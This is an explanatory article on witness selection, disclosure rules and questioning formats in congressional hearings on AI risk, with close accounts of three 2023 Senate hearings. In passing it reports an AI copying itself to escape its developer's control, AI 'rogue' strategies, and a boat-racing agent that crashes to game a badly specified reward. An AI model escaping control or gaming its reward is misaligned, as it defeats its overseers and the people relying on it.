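# Witness selection and hearing formats in legislative testimony on AI risk

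## How legislatures choose witnesses and divide up the questioning

Legislative testimony on AI risk is the evidence that researchers, company executives and other invited speakers give to lawmakers about the dangers of artificial intelligence and how soon they might arrive. In the United States, most of it comes at hearings, where a House or Senate committee hears short statements from a panel of witnesses and then questions them. UK parliamentary committees rely more on inquiries that run for months. Since 2023, both legislatures have called witnesses who disagree deeply about what AI will do. The rules of each event have determined who took part, how long each witness could speak and whether witnesses could answer one another.

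### The disagreement and its terms

Some researchers and company leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. They argue that developers do not know how to make a system more capable than themselves reliably do what they want. Others think AGI is far off and a catastrophe unlikely. Some of them believe today's methods cannot reach human-level intelligence, while others expect engineers to find and fix dangerous behaviour as systems improve.

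AGI here means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though speakers set the threshold differently. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of capability, will arrive. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or something comparable.

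A witness can expect AGI in three years and think it will be safe, or expect it in forty and think it will probably be fatal. Two witnesses may also disagree less than they seem to. If one uses "AGI" to mean a program that does most office work, and the other a machine that outperforms every living scientist, then forecasts of 2030 and 2050 are compatible. The same person could give a p(doom) of 20% for the whole century and 2% for the next ten years. Legislators cannot tell whether witnesses disagree unless somebody asks how each one defines AGI and what period each probability covers.

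A disagreement of this kind is aired if both forecasts reach the same legislators, reconciled if somebody finds its cause or the gap narrows, and ignored if it is neither aired nor reconciled. Witnesses can still disagree after it is reconciled, for example if legislators learn that the forecasts differ because one witness thinks safety tests will catch a dangerous system before release. Airing a disagreement takes only two people with opposed views, but it risks false balance, which means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly divided.

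### Filling the witness table

The committee chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing, on what subject and on which day. Committee aides make the case for the hearing in a memorandum. It covers the hearing's scope, the expected outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations", according to the preparation checklist in *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. In the House, the chair must normally announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead (Congressional Research Service, *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings*, 2025).

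The subject of a hearing already influences which experts legislators invite. They have little reason to call a witness whose concern is human extinction to a hearing on AI and office jobs.

Witnesses testify only by invitation. Staff look for candidates in universities, companies, government and interest groups, and often interview them first. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the Service's guide to arranging witnesses, committees generally try to cover a range of views but may invite people who hold only one. The two parties' staff usually agree on the list together. The party in control chooses the majority witnesses, and the other party chooses the minority witnesses.

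The minority's share of witnesses is set by custom, which varies by committee. *Parliamentary Boot Camp*, a 2011 House Committee on Rules training sheet for Republican members, lists two usual arrangements: a third of the witnesses, or one witness per panel. With one witness per panel, the minority gets one witness to the majority's three on a panel of four. The Senate Finance Committee's rules are more generous on paper. They let every member choose witnesses and direct staff to aim for a balance of views early in the hearings.

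Once the staff have a list of witnesses, the chair sends each one a formal letter with the purpose, time and place of the hearing, and sometimes a limit on the spoken statement. The committee also sets the panels and the order of speaking, which it can use to highlight a disagreement or obscure it. Committees often seat people with divergent views on one panel, and as the Service's analyst Christopher Davis wrote in *House Committee Hearings* (2007), they may place one witness so that he or she can refute another. They may also arrange academics and advocates in whatever order best conveys "the intent of the committee".

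### The minority witness rule

Besides bargaining for seats, the minority members of a House committee have a formal right to call witnesses of their own choosing on at least one day of a hearing. This right is in clause 2(j)(1) of House Rule XI, which congressional staff call the minority witness rule. A majority of the minority members must make the request to the chair before the hearing ends, and in recent cases they did so by letter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (November 2025). A request made after the hearing has begun will probably require the committee to sit for another day.

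The majority keeps considerable control over that day. It must invite the witnesses the minority selected, but the chair sets the date and place "under a reasonable schedule" and decides whether the witnesses appear singly or together and whether they testify under oath. The majority may add a later day with more of its own witnesses. The committee judges which testimony is pertinent and how long the minority's day should reasonably last, and it need not subpoena a minority witness who declines to come. A separate day also tends to prevent the two sets of experts from answering each other, because the minority's witnesses speak after the majority's have left.

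Under these terms, the minority gains more from a seat on the main panel than from a day of its own, and a majority that wants to finish in one sitting has reason to offer the seat. That is why the Congressional Research Service calls the rule a "backstop": the minority can use it if the majority refuses its witnesses, and in most hearings the majority does not refuse. The Service cites few House examples. Minority members of the Ways and Means Committee got their extra day in 2004, eight days after the first. Minority members also invoked the rule on the Judiciary Committee in 2005, over the renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act, and on the Financial Services Committee in 2017, where the second day came two days after the first.

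The Senate has nearly the same provision in paragraph 4(d) of its Rule XXVI, with an exception for the Appropriations Committee. Senators seldom invoke it either. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015) attributes this to the chamber's tradition of comity and each senator's influence over how legislation is handled, which together usually get the minority's witnesses heard without a formal demand.

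Congress created both rules in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970. Four years earlier, a joint committee had argued that hearings normally include witnesses for "both sides of the issue" and that the minority needed a safeguard for when they did not. That reasoning equates the two sides of an issue with the two parties, but opinions about when AGI will arrive do not divide neatly by party. If Republican and Democratic staff both pick witnesses who expect it soon, or both pick witnesses who never raise it, the safeguard does not bring in the views that neither party wanted.

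### Written statements and disclosure

Each witness files a written statement before the hearing. House committees must require one "to the greatest extent practicable", and most set a deadline 24 to 72 hours ahead. Senate rules call for it at least a day before, with an exception for Appropriations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for 2025 and 2026 set the deadline at 24 hours, or 48 if the committee gave two weeks' notice of the hearing, and the chair may turn away a witness who files late.

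At the hearing, the witness gives only an oral summary, customarily about five minutes long. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees seldom limit the length of the written statement, so an expert can use it to define AGI, give a range of dates and state the conditions attached to a p(doom). Members react mainly to the summary, but their aides have the full statements in advance and often draft the members' questions. An aide who compares two statements can therefore spot a conflict between forecasts before the hearing begins.

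In the House, the Truth-in-Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and a disclosure. The disclosure covers federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that the witness or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. Since 2021, witnesses have also had to declare whether they serve as a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject.

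The rule does not require witnesses to disclose money from private companies. That is an odd gap for hearings on AI, where an industry witness may be anyone who works for, invests in or represents companies that build or sell it. A chief executive has to declare the post, but a professor whose laboratory depends on grants from a technology company need not disclose them, and an investor who holds no office in a company need not disclose shares in it.

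Witnesses can also get around the form by saying they represent themselves rather than an organisation, which lets them leave out their employer's funding. *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, an article in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a foreign-policy think tank called the Quincy Institute, found that 90 of 137 think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee since 2021 testified in a personal capacity. Witnesses at House hearings on AI fill out the same form, but the proportion who testify in a personal capacity may differ. The Senate has no comparable requirement. Its Judiciary Committee's rules call for a statement and a curriculum vitae but not for funding information.

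### Five minutes for each member

Questioning follows the statements. Clause 2(j)(2) of House Rule XI allows every member who wishes to question each witness for five minutes, answers included. Read literally, this gives a member twenty minutes with a panel of four. In practice, the five minutes usually cover the whole panel, according to an older House guide, *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*.

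For a committee of 20 members and a panel of four witnesses, the text of the rule allows each member five minutes per witness, a total of 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. In practice, each member gets five minutes for the whole panel. That makes 100 minutes, or 25 per witness if members spread their questions evenly. This includes the time members spend talking, so if they speak for two of every five minutes, the witnesses share an hour, or 15 minutes each. A member who then asks all four for a timeline and a p(doom) can give each of them 45 seconds, enough to state two numbers but explain very little about what they mean.

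Those minutes are also split into 20 separate turns. The turns normally alternate between the parties, by seniority or order of arrival, and the next member may well want to ask about copyright or China. A witness who thinks another witness has just misled the committee has no right of reply, so a member has to use some of their own time to ask for one. The House Committee on Rules recommended doing this in its *Boot Camp* sheet. Under the heading "Point witnesses at one another", it advised members to put one witness's written claim to another and ask for an opinion.

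A House committee may adopt a rule or motion that lets a specified number of its members question a witness for longer than five minutes, up to an hour in total, with equal time for each party. It may give its staff a similar hour. With half an hour per party, a questioner could ask two experts for their forecasts, find that they define AGI differently, and ask both again using a single definition. The Congressional Research Service surveyed the 2025–2026 rules and found that ten House committees have standing rules for extended questioning by members. Any other House committee can allow it by motion.

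Senate rules set no limit on how long a senator may question a witness. Several committees have set their own, and some of these give each senator five minutes per witness until every senator present has had a turn. The Judiciary Committee's written rules contain no limit, so the chair decides how long each turn lasts.

In the House, the chair decides whether a panel faces a second round of questions, according to Co-Equal's *Guide to Oversight Procedural Rules in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2023), a manual for congressional oversight work. Members can also submit questions for the record, which witnesses answer in writing after the hearing. House rules don't cover this practice, but Co-Equal describes it as a common custom in which the chair forwards each member's questions. Committees often print the answers with the hearing. Because written answers aren't bound by the hearing's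 time limits, a member could send four experts the same definition of AGI and compare the dates by which they expect it. But the experts would answer separately, weeks after public attention has moved on, and none would have to respond to the others' answers.

### Closed forums and members' own events

House hearings are open to the public and cameras unless the committee votes to close them on narrow grounds, chiefly to protect national security, law-enforcement information or a person's reputation. For the first two grounds, a majority of the committee's members must be present for a recorded vote. If testimony might defame someone, a majority of those present can close the hearing, and the quorum can be as small as two members. Senate committees keep a transcript or recording even of closed meetings unless their members vote otherwise.

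In a closed forum, legislators and invited experts meet without press, public or official transcript. Because no committee is holding a hearing, the rights and duties described above do not apply. The minority cannot demand a day for its own witnesses, and nobody has to file a statement. The organisers can also drop the five-minute turns and let experts talk to one another. Committees have experimented with looser formats too. In 2006, the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* described seminars and roundtables where members and staff had "a free-flowing dialogue with knowledgeable outsiders". Some of these might not count as formal hearings.

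A single member can also invite experts to a panel in a Capitol meeting room and stream it to the public. The panel may look much like a hearing on video, but the host chooses every speaker and the other party has no right to a seat. A member acting alone also cannot subpoena anyone who declines.

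## May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery before a Senate subcommittee

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee opened a series of hearings on how to regulate AI. Three witnesses sat on one panel for nearly three hours: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. Thirteen senators questioned them, including four who were not on the subcommittee. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, gave each senator seven minutes, two more than House members get.

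### How the panel came together

The two parties seem to have picked the witnesses jointly. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator Chris Coons thanks Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, for working together on the panel. Hawley's staff described him as co-chair in a press release, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). Nobody at the hearing called any of the three a majority or minority witness. Coons may have thanked them only out of politeness, and his remark does not show who first proposed each witness.

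Blumenthal explained one of the choices when he told Altman that the senators wanted him there because he had been constructive about the dangers of AI as well as its promise. Montgomery represented an older company that sells AI to businesses, and she also sat on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission. Marcus was the critic, and Blumenthal introduced him as well known for challenging contemporary AI. Before the hearing, Fortune (2023) identified him as one of the experts who had asked companies to pause work on more powerful models for six months. He had founded AI companies himself, but only Altman and Montgomery came as industry witnesses.

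None of the three witnesses came to argue that AI would probably kill everyone, or that such fears were nonsense. Altman had written the starkest warning of anyone on the panel, while Marcus doubted that AGI was close and worried mainly about the systems already on sale.

### Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal asked the first questions. He asked whether independent laboratories should publish scorecards on AI systems, then turned to employment. He quoted Altman's statement that the development of superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Before Altman could reply, Blumenthal said Altman may have had in mind the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared that concern.

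Blumenthal had strangely read a sentence about humanity's continued existence as a concern about mass unemployment, and Altman did not correct him. Altman said that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was a tool rather than a creature, that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that it would eliminate some jobs and create better ones. He did not name a nightmare, and Blumenthal did not ask again, but invited the other two witnesses to react. Montgomery took up "the jobs point" and described IBM's retraining programmes. Neither she nor Altman mentioned human extinction in their answers, although Blumenthal's question had begun with it.

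Marcus spoke last. He returned to the scorecards, then turned to jobs. He was more pessimistic than Altman, predicting that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human work, perhaps in 50 years. Without being asked, he then said, "I don't know if I'm allowed to do this," and added that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. Altman had never told the senators what that fear was, and Marcus thought they should find out. Blumenthal asked Altman if he wanted to respond.

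Altman said jobs mattered, but his worst fear was that the AI industry would do "significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Blumenthal then gave the floor to Hawley, who asked about language models that predict public opinion.

Marcus got only part of what he wanted. The senators now knew that Altman feared something worse than unemployment, but "significant harm to the world" could describe a financial crash or a stolen election, and it is far weaker than the sentence Blumenthal had read out. The senators did not learn whether Altman still believed that sentence, or how likely he thought the outcome was, because none of them asked him directly.

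Even this much depended on the seating and the order of speaking. Marcus sat at the same table as Altman, answered after him and knew his views well enough to notice the omission. Blumenthal, the chair, was also lenient. His turn is roughly 1,800 words long in the transcript, which takes more than ten minutes at an ordinary speaking pace, so Marcus probably spoke up after the seven minutes were over. A junior senator held to the time limit might have moved on before reaching him. Marcus would also have had no chance to speak up if Altman had answered last or testified on a separate panel, or if Blumenthal had held the witnesses strictly to the question.

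### What the witnesses said about AGI

None of the three mentioned AGI in their opening remarks. Montgomery called AI "just a tool" and said that today's systems were within human control. Marcus warned that chatbots would spread lies on a new scale and threaten democracy. As he described it to the senators, the material attached to or linked in his written statement covered similar subjects: how chatbots change users' opinions, what flaws to expect in GPT-4 and why the world might need an international AI agency.

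Altman's tone differed slightly between his written and spoken testimony. His written statement, which OpenAI published as *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), opens with the "tremendous possibilities" of safe and beneficial AI. In the equivalent passage of his spoken opening, he added that AI "creates serious risks", and he went on to suggest that the government license models above a certain level of capability. Both versions differed more from the warning Blumenthal quoted a few minutes later than they did from each other.

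During questioning, Marcus guessed that AGI was 50 years away and said that nobody knew whether AI would transform employment in 10 years or 100. Late in the hearing, Blumenthal asked him how soon self-aware or self-learning systems might be practical. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, but that systems that substantially improve themselves could arrive in 2 years or in 20, because researchers had yet to invent some of the basic methods. That estimate is in some tension with his guess about AGI, since AGI might arrive long before the 2070s if an AI system could make itself much more capable in two years. Blumenthal didn't ask Marcus how the two estimates fitted together, and he didn't ask Altman, whose company was trying to build AGI, how soon such systems might be practical.

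Altman never gave a date for AGI. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that it "may take a long time" and that he was not sure. Near the end, he said that the senators had been right to spend most of the hearing on current risks, but that they should also discuss more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal replied that he had talked to Altman privately, and that the danger from such systems might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus, who had guessed that morning that AGI was 50 years away, did not object and instead vouched for Altman's sincerity.

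Altman's two remarks may be consistent with each other, since the first was about AGI and the second about systems more capable than GPT-4. They may also be consistent with Marcus's figure of 50 years. Nobody at the hearing defined AGI, so the senators could not tell whether the statements conflicted. Montgomery offered no forecast.

### Where time ran out

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised extinction more bluntly than anyone else. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and asked each for two or three reforms. Because they had to accept the premise, none said how plausible it was. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, an agency to monitor products afterwards and more money for safety research. He then said that safety had a short-term and a long-term side and that both needed attention,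 but Kennedy cut him off to hear from Altman.

Altman proposed a licensing agency, independent audits and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. That example was the most specific description of a catastrophic danger that anyone gave that day. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules, and after that how much money he made.

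Hirono came closest to raising the conflict over timelines. Altman told her that the case for licensing rested on the approach of AGI rather than on what current models could do. She then asked Marcus what sort of scheme he would want, especially for AGI. He explained why he favoured reviews like those for new drugs, and cited Auto-GPT, a program that let language models write code and use the internet, as something that already frightened him. Hirono did not ask the obvious follow-up, which was whether Congress should build a licensing agency now for a technology that Marcus thought might be 50 years away.

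Hirono told him she was running out of time. She used the rest of it to criticise Montgomery's proposal to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and finished without letting Montgomery answer. She had touched on three rival ideas of what the law should be for in a single turn. The next senator, Alex Padilla, asked about languages other than English.

Seven minutes was enough on other subjects, however, so the time limit does not explain everything. Senator Lindsey Graham, for example, asked all three witnesses whether Congress should create an AI agency. Altman and Marcus said yes, Montgomery said she didn't think so, and Graham pressed her on it.

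Hawley did the same with the six-month pause. Marcus had signed the letter calling for it, but now said he took it "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back the release of AI products to about 100 million people without outside review. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards that a model would have to meet. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus and Altman were closer than Marcus's signature on the letter suggested, because both cared more about safety checks than about a fixed number of months.

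Any senator could have asked all three witnesses when they expected AGI or how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Most senators were more interested in elections, copyright, children and liability, and many said they were afraid of repeating Congress's failure to regulate social media.

### The questions for the record

Four senators sent Altman written questions after the hearing. His answers, dated 22 June, appear in *Questions for the Record* (2023). Kennedy's questions came closest to catastrophic risk. He asked which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tested for and which tests a model had to pass before release. Altman answered the first question by enclosing the company's report on the risks of GPT-4. He answered the second by describing a process in which a safety board reviews the models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. He said OpenAI sometimes sets numerical targets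 and at other times judges whether its understanding of a model's risks has "converged" to a stable point.

Altman told Kennedy at the hearing that the government should require "specific tests", but his written answers gave no fixed list of tests for his own company's models. He gave Kennedy and Senator Richard Durbin the same written answer, word for word, to two different questions about regulation. In it he supported licences for future models but did not mention the new agency he had listed first when speaking to Kennedy at the hearing. Because he was answering in writing, neither Marcus nor anyone else was there to point this out.

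Durbin's other questions were about children and legal liability, and Senator Thom Tillis asked about copyright. Durbin, Tillis and Kennedy did not ask when Altman expected AGI or what he had meant by his sentence about the existence of humanity. Blumenthal, who had read that sentence aloud, began his own written questions by asking about payment for artists and journalists.

### Candour, or the companies' terms

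Durbin called the hearing historic because he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them. Blumenthal thought the willingness to take part was genuine, and Senator Cory Booker thought it was one of the best hearings he had attended in that Congress. The senators' praise had some basis, since a chief executive told them under oath that his industry might do serious harm to the world and agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business. CBS News (2023) put Altman's phrase "go quite wrong" in a headline.

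Others thought the companies steered the hearing. The newsletter Last Week in AI, in *Decoding the Discussion*, reported that some observers found the interaction "almost too friendly". Two of the three witnesses worked for companies that Congress was thinking of regulating, a pattern that Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found across the subcommittee's hearings. Marcus gave no answers during the turns of Padilla, Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn. Kennedy accepted Altman's offer to recommend people who could run the new rules. The companies' support for regulation did not last, and by May 2025 Altman was among the executives urging a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

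OpenAI and IBM disagreed about creating a new agency, though, and Marcus, the outsider, sided with Altman on that and on most other proposals, so the witnesses did not divide along company lines. Marcus also gave the most distant date for AGI. The companies benefited most from how little they had to explain. Altman could be frank about wanting regulation and still stay vague about the danger that was supposed to justify it. The senators were grateful for his support for regulation and rarely pressed him on the danger.

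Marcus and Altman barely aired their disagreement over timelines. Marcus said 50 years in the first turn of questioning, and Altman said "maybe not super far" in the second round, more than an hour later. Padilla was moving between two hearings and Ossoff had a meeting at noon, so some senators may have heard one estimate and missed the other. Nobody reconciled the two estimates. The question of catastrophic risk counts as ignored, rather than aired or reconciled, because the senators never had a disagreement to weigh. Blumenthal read out one extreme view, its author softened it, and no witness said how likely it was or argued that it was wrong.

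## July and September 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell on one panel, LeCun on another

Blumenthal and Hawley held their subcommittee's second hearing on AI on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman's appearance. The three witnesses, who all took catastrophic risk seriously, were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot; Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley. On 19 September, the Senate Intelligence Committee heard Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought that machines were still far from human intelligence and that companies should share their basic models openly. Bengio and LeCun had both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, but they testified to different committees.

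### Three forecasts of different things

Blumenthal called the July hearing to get specific recommendations that he could turn into law, not to find out whether AI was dangerous. He had read the witnesses' written statements, and he opened by crediting them with "objective, fact-based views" of risks that included human extinction. His office had announced a mix of academic and industry leaders in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Amodei was the only industry witness.

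Amodei said that bias and misinformation were already here, that people would misuse AI for science and engineering in the medium term, and that models might threaten humanity in the long term, once they became truly autonomous. He spent most of his opening on the medium term. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to see whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said current systems could supply some of the knowledge that textbooks and Google lack, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that AI systems would supply the rest within two to three years.

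Bengio said researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but he and many others now believed it could come within "a few years or decades". The prospect of it arriving within five years worried him most, because governments would need longer than that to prepare. He feared both people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that develop strategies at odds with human values.

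Russell defined AGI, which nobody had done in May, as machines that match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension. He gave no date for it, but said that many researchers saw it on the horizon and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were one piece of the puzzle.

Russell's main concern was how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. He described the "King Midas problem", in which a system pursues exactly the objective it was given, but the objective is wrong. Social media algorithms, for example, learned to manipulate and polarise people because their designers had set them to maximise clicks. He added that developers of language models do not even know what the models' objectives are.

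### "All of you agree"

In the second round of questions, Blumenthal merged these forecasts. He brought up superhuman AI and said, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." He added that it was perhaps only a couple of years away, and described a machine that might decide on its own to create a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply.

None of the witnesses had said this at the hearing. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people making weapons with the help of AI. He now told Blumenthal that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio replied "I completely agree", but added that the timeline was very uncertain and could be a few years or a couple of decades, as he had written in his statement. Russell did not mention timing. Blumenthal did not acknowledge either correction and gave the floor to Hawley, who asked where most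 AI chips are made.

Bengio had also told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100. That would reduce a 20% risk to 0.2%, or a 1% risk to 0.01%, and Congress might reasonably act very differently in the two cases. Bengio mentioned "my calculations", but no senator asked to hear them or asked any witness for a p(doom).

The witnesses also proposed different remedies, although each said he agreed with the others. Amodei wanted models to pass rigorous safety tests before release and the government to fund research on better tests. He did not mind whether a new or an existing agency enforced the testing. Bengio wanted a single agency, licences, and as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also proposed that non-profit laboratories in several allied countries develop defences against rogue AI. Russell emphasised forced recalls.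 If a system broke certain rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons, the company would have to withdraw it until it could show that this would never happen again.

Russell and Amodei may have had a more basic disagreement about how to establish that a model is safe. Amodei said that once inspectors could measure a model's dangers, "it's all going to work out well". Russell preferred mathematical guarantees to what he called best-effort ones, and said that the inner workings of language models remained a mystery. Applied strictly, his standard might keep Claude off the market, since Amodei admitted that Anthropic's training method could not ensure that Claude followed its principles. A senator could have asked Russell whether any amount of testing would make a model like Claude safe enough to sell.

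Hawley came closest when he asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell suggested an agency and recalls, Bengio suggested investment in safety, and Amodei suggested testing, which he wanted in place by 2025 or 2026. Hawley thanked them and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data. He had other priorities. His office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says he asked about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. Amy Klobuchar asked mostly about faked election material and scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

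Blumenthal also mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development, but he said he didn't think a pause would happen and then asked about foreign competitors. The three witnesses never said whether they wanted a pause.

### LeCun before the Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified with Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies China's AI industry, and Benjamin Jensen, who teaches at the Marine Corps University and works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The official record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows that the subject was very different from July's. The chair, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to know how US intelligence agencies could keep their lead and what China was doing. Senators had five minutes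 each, in order of seniority.

LeCun therefore gave his views on human-level AI in answers to questions about other things. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked why everyone had suddenly started talking about AI when it dated back to 1956. LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly believed some new idea would lead to machines as intelligent as humans, and had been wrong each time. He thought they were still wrong. Current systems handled language fluently, he said, but nobody knew how to train a machine as efficiently as people and animals learn, which was why no household robot could clear the dinner table. Cornyn then asked Ding about regulation.

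The July panel had also drawn on history, but for the opposite lesson. Blumenthal quoted a story from Russell's written statement about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal took it as a warning against underestimating human ingenuity. Neither this story nor LeCun's history of frequent overoptimism among AI researchers is much of a guide to language models, but a senator who had heard both would at least have known that experts have been too sceptical as well as too hopeful.

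LeCun gave a fuller answer when Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked what exactly he was proposing on open source. He said that the government should neither require companies to publish their models nor regulate open models "out of existence". He acknowledged that some people thought future AI would be too dangerous for the public to have, but he thought openness was how to make it safe. He then asked the senators to imagine that AI had reached human-level intelligence, "let's say a decade or two from now", though he warned that the number might be wrong. He said everyone would have a staff of AI assistants, possibly smarter than their employer, and that he was used to working with people smarter than himself.

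LeCun's estimate of a decade or two falls mostly within Bengio's range and is much sooner than the 50 years Marcus had guessed in May. So LeCun and Bengio disagreed less about when human-level AI would arrive than about what would happen afterwards. Russell had asked how people could control machines more powerful than themselves, and LeCun's answer was, in effect, that people already manage staff who are cleverer than they are. Russell would presumably have objected that a manager has some idea what the staff want. Before anyone could ask LeCun about this, Senator Angus King of Maine, a committee member, interrupted with a question about job losses.

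The committee heard about the Midas problem from Ding. When Ossoff asked about the risks of adopting AI too quickly, Ding described an AI system meant to steer a boat through a course as fast as possible. Its programmers had specified the reward badly, and it learned to crash the boat because that earned the most points. Ossoff took this as an example of short-run and long-run incentives, then turned to Jensen. Ossoff did not ask LeCun, the only AI researcher on the panel, whether a far more capable system might fail in the same way. Warner later compared the boat to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

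### The same argument about open models, in two rooms

The two panels disagreed most directly over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download. In July, Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had written to Meta about its Llama model, and he suggested that business motives had driven the release. Bengio said that publishing dangerous software let bad actors exploit it without much expertise or computing power. Russell compared the practice to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets and wanted the companies to bear some liability.

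Amodei was more moderate. He thought the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks and said he might not object to them, but he worried about the larger ones to come. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do. It can do none of this once it publishes the model. Amodei wanted to put this problem to supporters of open release and "challenge them to solve it".

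LeCun, an obvious person to challenge, was not at the July hearing. In September, Senator Martin Heinrich asked him how Meta judged whether a model was safe to release. LeCun said that Meta had let only vetted researchers download the first Llama. For Llama 2, he said, it had removed the most toxic material from the training data, spent thousands of hours trying to provoke the model into dangerous answers, and offered rewards to people who reported flaws. He added that open language models had been available for three years before that and that the harm had not materialised.

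This was a good answer about existing models, but Amodei had mostly conceded that point. His question was what a company could do if someone misused a much more powerful model after its release, and LeCun's description of testing before release does not settle that. Warner asked both LeCun and Ding about the risks of openness. Ding partly agreed with Amodei, apparently without knowing it. He thought open source was useful for basic infrastructure, but for specific powerful models he preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company keeps the model and sets rules for its use. The September panel therefore aired the disagreement about openness, though the objections came from a political scientist rather than someone who builds or studies such models.

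### One senator on both lists

The Senate Judiciary Committee's record lists five senators at the July hearing: Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Blackburn and Ossoff. Fourteen attended in September, and only Ossoff is on both lists. He does not speak in the July transcript, so he may have stayed for only part of the hearing. In September he said that the debate had tilted too far towards risk, but he didn't raise any of July's arguments with LeCun. Cornyn was the only other senator on both the subcommittee and the Intelligence Committee, and he is not on the July list.

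No senator asked either panel to respond to the other. LeCun had not yet testified when the July panel met, but the senators in September could have asked his panel about the July testimony. Eleven of them asked questions in the first round, and none mentioned Amodei, Bengio or Russell.

King's last question suggests that little from the July hearing had reached the September committee. He asked the witnesses to name, after the hearing, four problems that Congress should address, because senators could not start writing a law until they knew its purpose. Hawley had made a very similar request in July, in a subcommittee King did not sit on, and received three answers during the hearing.

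The senators also missed that a witness on each panel cautioned against exaggerating the threat from China. In July, Russell, who had recently returned from China, told Blumenthal that Americans had "slightly overstated" it. In September, Marco Rubio, the Intelligence Committee's senior Republican, worried about the United States limiting its own AI if an adversary accepted no limits, and Ding advised the committee not to overhype China's abilities. Rubio would have had more reason to believe Ding if he had known that Russell, a computer scientist with very different concerns, had reached a similar view.

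This separation did not require planning, because each committee invited people who suited its own subject, and no senator or aide had the job of comparing one committee's experts with another's. The Senate's timetable made comparison even harder, since a third panel was due to start in another building at 2:30 on 19 September, two minutes before Warner opened his hearing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists three more experts, from research institutes including the RAND Corporation, who came to discuss technological threats to national security.

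### The case for calling people who agree

A committee that wants to know how to reduce a danger can reasonably call the people who have studied it. Russell had worked on the control of AI for a decade, and Anthropic had conducted its own study of biological risks. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended the witnesses and senators for a substantive discussion of existential risk. The transcript supports that praise, though it is unsurprising from an advocacy group that shares the witnesses' concern.

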